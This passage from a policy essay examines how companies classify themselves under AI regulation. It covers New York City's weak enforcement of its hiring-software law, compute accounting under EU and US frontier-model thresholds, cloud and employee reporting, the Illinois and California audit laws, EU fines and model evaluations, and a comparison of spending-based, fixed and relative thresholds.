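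The State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the audit's criticisms. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. The same post reports that the city received two complaints in the whole period and directed only three of the auditors' 12 test calls about the law to the right place.

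The 17 problems are not a rate of violation, because one company may have had several and 32 is a small number. But trained auditors found much more than the city had, which shows that part of the silence came from poor checking. Better checking would not remove all of it. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed neither an audit nor their use of AI. The students could not classify those employers either.

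The city relied on complaints, but applicants who receive no notice that software scored them do not know to complain. DCWP told the city council that it had not received a significant number of complaints and would keep to an "education-first approach", but one would expect few complaints whether employers were obeying the law or ignoring it. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

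### Three kinds of response compared

| | Designing to the limit | Claiming an exemption | Staying silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A800, H800 and H20 chips | Listed system under Article 6(3) | Employer with no published audit |
| What outsiders can see | The product and its specifications | From December 2027, a database entry with the condition but not the reasons | Nothing |
| What the authority can see | The same, plus company records | The provider's full assessment, on request | Whatever an investigation finds |
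| Lawful? | Yes, if the specifications are true | If the condition really applies | Depends on facts that only the employer knows |

The Bureau of Industry and Security responded to the A800 within about a year because it could see which of its two limits Nvidia had used. New York's department had no such information. After two years, neither it nor anyone else could say whether the definition of "substantially assist" was too narrow, employers were misreading it, or few employers used covered tools. Each problem would need a different remedy. An exemption that creates a file falls between these two cases, because an authority can learn how providers read the rule if it requests enough of the files.

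How much a response undermines a rule's purpose is separate from how hard it is to check compliance. Nvidia's chips complied fully with the export controls, and this was easy to check, but they gave Chinese developers much of what the controls were meant to deny them. Many of the New York employers that disclosed nothing may use no hiring software at all, in which case their silence does not undermine the rule.

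Giving up the regulated activity does not guarantee the intended result either. Columbia News Service reported that some New York employers had stopped using hiring software, even though the city was not enforcing its law on such software. Their applicants are better off if the software was biased, but the people who replaced it may be biased too, and no law requires an employer to audit them.

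## Checks on a party's own classification

New York City could learn little from employers that published nothing, because its hiring law did not require them to record why they considered themselves out of scope. Requiring such a record is the least burdensome check on self-classification. Stronger checks draw on information from someone other than the reporting party, or have someone else decide whether that party is in scope.

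### Compute accounts and written reasons

An itemised compute account lists each large block of computation in a project and records whether the developer counted it and why. Casper and colleagues ask for one in their accounting principles. If the invented company with a total of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP had also abandoned one training run, it might write the account below.

| Item | FLOP | Counted? | Company's reason |
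|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.2 × 10^24 | Yes | |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes | |
| Private synthetic data | 1.0 × 10^24 | Yes | |
| Abandoned run | 1.1 × 10^24 | No | Only the staff learned from it |
| Parent model's training | 5 × 10^25 | No | The Commission's guidelines exclude it |

An official who reads this can ask whether the company reused anything from the abandoned run. If it kept the weights and trained them further, the run counts, and the total rises to 1.08 × 10^25, above the European threshold. An official who saw only 9.7 × 10^24 would not know about the run.

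The company still makes every choice in the table, but it can no longer hide those choices or invent reasons for them two years later. The check fails if the company leaves out a row, so officials need other records, such as chip logs or invoices, to compare the table with. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, describes the lack of an agreed standard for measuring training compute among developers and researchers, and most estimates include only the final pre-training run. Separate rows help with this problem because a reader who prefers another counting rule can use it to recalculate the total.

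Even an honest developer would be unsure how to fill in some rows. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give two examples in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all the compute used to run it might count as training compute. If a large model discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a small model, part of the large model's compute might count toward the small one. They add that two states with identically worded rules could answer these questions differently, so a model might be covered in one state and not in the other. Written reasons would show regulators how companies were answering these questions, though they would not settle them.

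A duty to keep records has to start well below the main threshold, or companies just under that threshold will have no records to show. The chemical weapons treaty similarly sets a lower threshold for declaration than for inspection. The American states could start the duty at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold for a frontier model. A run of that size costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, with chips that perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. Keeping the records would take a few days of an engineer's time, which would add very little to that cost.

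### Reports from data centres and employees

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations, and from companies with very large computing clusters. A cluster was in scope if it could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had sufficiently fast connections between its machines. The proposal was meant to carry out Executive Order 14110, and the department had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order.

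A cluster at the proposed limit needs about 12 days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, or about a month at 40 per cent of that speed. The department would therefore have learned from the reports which companies were able to train a frontier model, and could have asked them what they had trained.

Cloud providers could supply a closer check. If a provider reports that it rented a developer 10,000 chips for 1.8 million seconds, and each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, the developer cannot have used more than 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP on those chips. A declared figure of 5 × 10^24 would mean that the chips ran at 28 per cent of their peak, which is low but possible. A figure of 10^24 would mean less than 6 per cent, which the developer would need to explain.

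The provider knows how long the chips ran but often not whether they trained a model, repeated a failed run or answered customers' questions. A developer can also rent from several providers, and a regulator then has to find all their reports and add up the totals. If a developer owns its data centre, the provider's report and the developer's report come from the same company. The scope of a rule for clusters can also be disputed, and the condition on connection speed resembles the one that Nvidia avoided with the A800. Customers who rent chips for weather forecasts would have to accept that their provider tells the government about them.

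Transformer's 2024 opinion piece *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that secret training runs are very unlikely, since few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That is plausible, but a developer that reads the rule narrowly can report its chip time accurately and still leave an abandoned run out of its total. Data-centre reports are therefore most useful against lies, which are probably rarer than narrow readings.

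Employees know more about what the chips did. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, enrolled text) bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general about a suspected violation. The act defines that term as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the engineer who adds up the operations may not qualify, even though she would be the first to know that the total was wrong. If she doesn't, she would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which the act leaves in place.

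### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the similar laws of California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national standard, because the developers they cover operate nationwide.

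A large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties on safety frameworks and release reports, describes any material departures, and assesses its internal controls.

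This audit starts after the company has classified itself. A developer that puts its largest model at 9.9 × 10^25 operations does not hire an auditor, so nobody examines the count. If a company accepts that it is covered, an auditor can ask why it published no report on a particular model, or why it treated a big update as minor. But the act requires each developer to describe in its own framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report, so the auditor may be able to check only that the company followed its own test.

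Secrecy weakens the audit further. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The developer then publishes a redacted audit report and sends the state the same version. If officials ask for access to the report, the act again allows redactions. The X Radio, a local news site, reports that legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information after concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others, and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028.

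California has started by regulating the auditors, with two bills that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, according to CIO Dive. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which the assessed company must not control. The other law, AB 1405, sets up a registry of AI auditors. According to a digest that CalMatters carried before the bill's final passage, it would ban auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it, and remove auditors from the registry for violations.

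SB 813 does not require any developer to be audited. It gives companies a mild incentive to volunteer, because an audit that meets an identified standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm. A developer just below 10^26 operations could use an audit to confirm its count, but the developers most likely to volunteer are those that already expect a favorable result. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the California laws are groundwork for later audit requirements, which seems the best way to understand them. If legislators write such a requirement, it should cover the decision that a company is out of scope.

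### Fines and the European power to evaluate

A fine leaves the classification to the company but makes a wrong one more expensive. In Illinois, a large frontier developer that operates without filing a disclosure statement risks only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of even the smallest company in the class. For failing to publish a required document or hire an auditor, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These larger penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers, such as one with revenues of $80 million, must also publish release reports, but the section on civil penalties does not mention them.

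Illinois also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception probably protects a company that announces a total based on a defensible way of counting. It does not cover missing documents, so a company that wrongly concludes it is exempt can still be penalized for failing to publish a report, although a court would consider the severity of the violation.

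Fines under the EU's AI Act are larger. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €600 million risks a fine of up to €18 million. The grounds include giving a wrong or misleading answer to a request for information. The Commission can ask a provider how it arrived at a figure of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the risk of a fine gives the provider a strong reason to answer truthfully.

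If the answers are not enough, the European Commission can evaluate the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, from July 2026, sets out how. The Commission may demand access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model. It can ask for all the access that the provider's own employees have, and more. It may also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the testers tried. By comparison, an auditor in Illinois may not be allowed to take notes away.

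Such an evaluation tests what the model can do, which a count of operations can't establish, instead of relying on the provider's judgement. It would be the natural check on a distilled model that performs far better than its reported compute suggests. But the Commission chooses which models to test, and it is unlikely to choose one it has never heard of. Before it appoints an outside expert to do the testing, it must also consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Because the field is small, this may count against many of the people who know these models best.

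### Covering companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of the arguments about models by covering companies instead. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

Nobody would then have to decide whether a distilled model's compute total includes its parent's, or whether the tenth update is a new model. The company would report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in anything it trains, stores or deploys, and would disclose major decisions between reports. The rules could also cover dangers not tied to any one model, such as a badly guarded training method or a disloyal employee. California's revenue test gives lighter duties to a company with $80 million in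 sales and $5 billion from investors. But a spending test would cover that company fully once it spent $1 billion in a year.

A spending test still leaves a company some discretion over what it counts. The sample text covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of giving a model abilities comparable to typical human cognition, and a company could say that it only wants a better coding assistant. It could more easily change how it allocates shared costs. For example, a company might spend $700 million on language models, $500 million on software that recommends videos, and $400 million on chips that both teams use. An accountant could defend dividing the chip costs by the number of staff in each team or by each team's hours of use. The first method might assign $250 million to the language models, for a total of $950 million, and the second $350 million, for a total of $1.05 billion.

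A company might also divide its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law has long dealt with this, for example by treating companies under common control as one employer or one bank. They add that so few firms work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. Their argument is convincing for subsidiaries, and the state laws already add up affiliates' revenue. It is less convincing for the company with shared chips, which can get below $1 billion without a second entity.

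Ball and Ramakrishnan's more serious worry is that a spending test would cover too few developers. If models well behind the frontier can one day help people make biological weapons, the test will miss small firms with dangerous models. They write that they do not have "any very good answer" for those firms. Compute thresholds also miss cheaply distilled models, so this is more a reason to add another test, such as designation, than to prefer compute.

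Transformer argues for keeping a threshold for models because governments need an easy way to decide which ones to test. Testing every model for dangerous abilities would overburden start-ups, and criteria such as the number of users can be applied only after release, which is too late. The timing objection doesn't apply to annual spending, which companies budget in advance. But a company that spends $2 billion may release forty models in a year, and someone still has to choose which ones need a full assessment.

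Ball and Ramakrishnan warn against using capability to decide whether the law applies at all. If finding a dangerous ability brings a developer into scope, the developer has a reason not to look for one.

They also discuss mixed designs, including a law that covers a whole company once it has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations. The state laws partly follow this design. The hardest design to escape would cover any company that exceeds either the spending limit or the compute limit. If the company with the shared chips had also trained a very large model, it could not avoid that rule by changing its accounts.

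### Fixed and relative thresholds

Someone has to keep a threshold up to date, whatever it measures. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed fixed compute thresholds. They projected the world's total AI computation, expecting it to grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of it would train models for release. They divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They also counted the models that a relative threshold would cover, meaning those within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far.

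| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The first number in each cell is the median, and the range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure, if the method is right. The columns for the fixed thresholds show running totals, which include old models that may no longer be in use, while the column for the relative threshold counts only each year's new models. This exaggerates how much more stable the relative threshold is. Subtracting each year's median from the next gives roughly 17 new models above the American threshold of 10^26 in 2026 and 34 in 2028, compared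 with a steady 15 or so for the relative threshold. The two would therefore cover about the same number of new models in 2026 and diverge only later. Above the European threshold, the number of new models rises from about 32 in 2026 to 48 in 2028.

The forecasts are hard to compare with the real figures for 2026 because developers publish so few compute totals that any count is an estimate. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning cited estimates of about 30 public models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months, which roughly fits the 32 new ones forecast for that year. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's 24 if it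 refers to the start of the year, and near the bottom of their range if it refers to the end.

Their method reproduced the real counts for 2020 to 2023 within its ranges, but this is weak support because the researchers had fitted it to data from those same years. Its estimate of 23 models above 10^25 for the end of 2024 is better evidence, since Epoch had found 24, although the researchers had set the size of that year's largest model by hand. The database leaves out models that are not notable, which makes the medians more likely to be too low. The medians may also be too high for any one law, because they include models outside its scope, such as those available only in China.

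A relative threshold, such as one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, would keep the number of covered models manageable, but a developer can't apply it without knowing its rivals' compute. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, and a company at 4 × 10^25 is exempt. If the leader counts its compute narrowly and reports 3 × 10^26, the threshold drops to 3 × 10^25 and the same company is covered. The leader is covered either way, and might want its competitor to be covered too.

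A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish only the resulting threshold. Kumar and Manning describe a version that fixes the largest run at the start of each three-month period, so that developers would know the threshold in advance. But anyone could learn the leader's compute by multiplying the threshold by ten. A foreign or secret project might also be larger than any run the regulator knew about.

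Kumar and Manning also note that a relative threshold makes sense only if a model's danger depends on its distance from the frontier. A model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer when another company trains a model ten times as large. For such capabilities, a fixed threshold is better, even if it covers more models each year.

Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. This definition would track the danger more closely, but developers would again depend on tests that can give the same model a time horizon of 11 hours or 270 hours. A simpler option is to keep a numerical threshold and let an agency change it after a review on a set date. The European Commission can change its threshold but has no fixed timetable for doing so, while California reviews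 its threshold every year but leaves any change to the legislature.

### Paperwork, secrets and official discretion

Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that companies will manipulate their counts to stay just below a compute threshold, and that regulators will use up scarce experts investigating them without improving safety. Requiring companies to keep accounts but not submit them would avoid much of this. Under the forecast for the end of 2026, companies would keep accounts for about 77 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, instead of 24, and officials could request ten sets of accounts a year. They should choose some of the ten at random. New York City waited for complaints and received two, and a regulator that asks only when it is suspicious will miss companies that attract no attention.

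Confidentiality is a stronger objection to compute accounts than cost. A competitor would learn much about how a company makes its models from the rows for reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Officials or auditors could read the full account at the company's office, while the public saw only the total and the reasons for any omissions. Illinois already requires developers to describe what kind of information they have redacted and why. Giving outside testers access to weights is riskier, because each tester is another person someone might steal the weights from. The European Commission must therefore assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them.

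Expensive checks should apply only to larger developers, while cheap ones can also cover small developers. Illinois does this by charging only large frontier developers for audits and for running the scheme. Registered developers split the administrative costs, so each also has a small financial reason to point out a competitor that has not registered.

Giving officials more say also creates risks. A company that has reserved chips for a year cannot plan if an agency may lower the threshold halfway through, so a new threshold should apply only to training runs that start after the change. Officials can misjudge a model or favour one company over another. The Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine. But in urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if, at first sight, the evidence shows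 a violation and a risk of serious damage. A provider that had classified its model correctly could lose months of sales before proving it.
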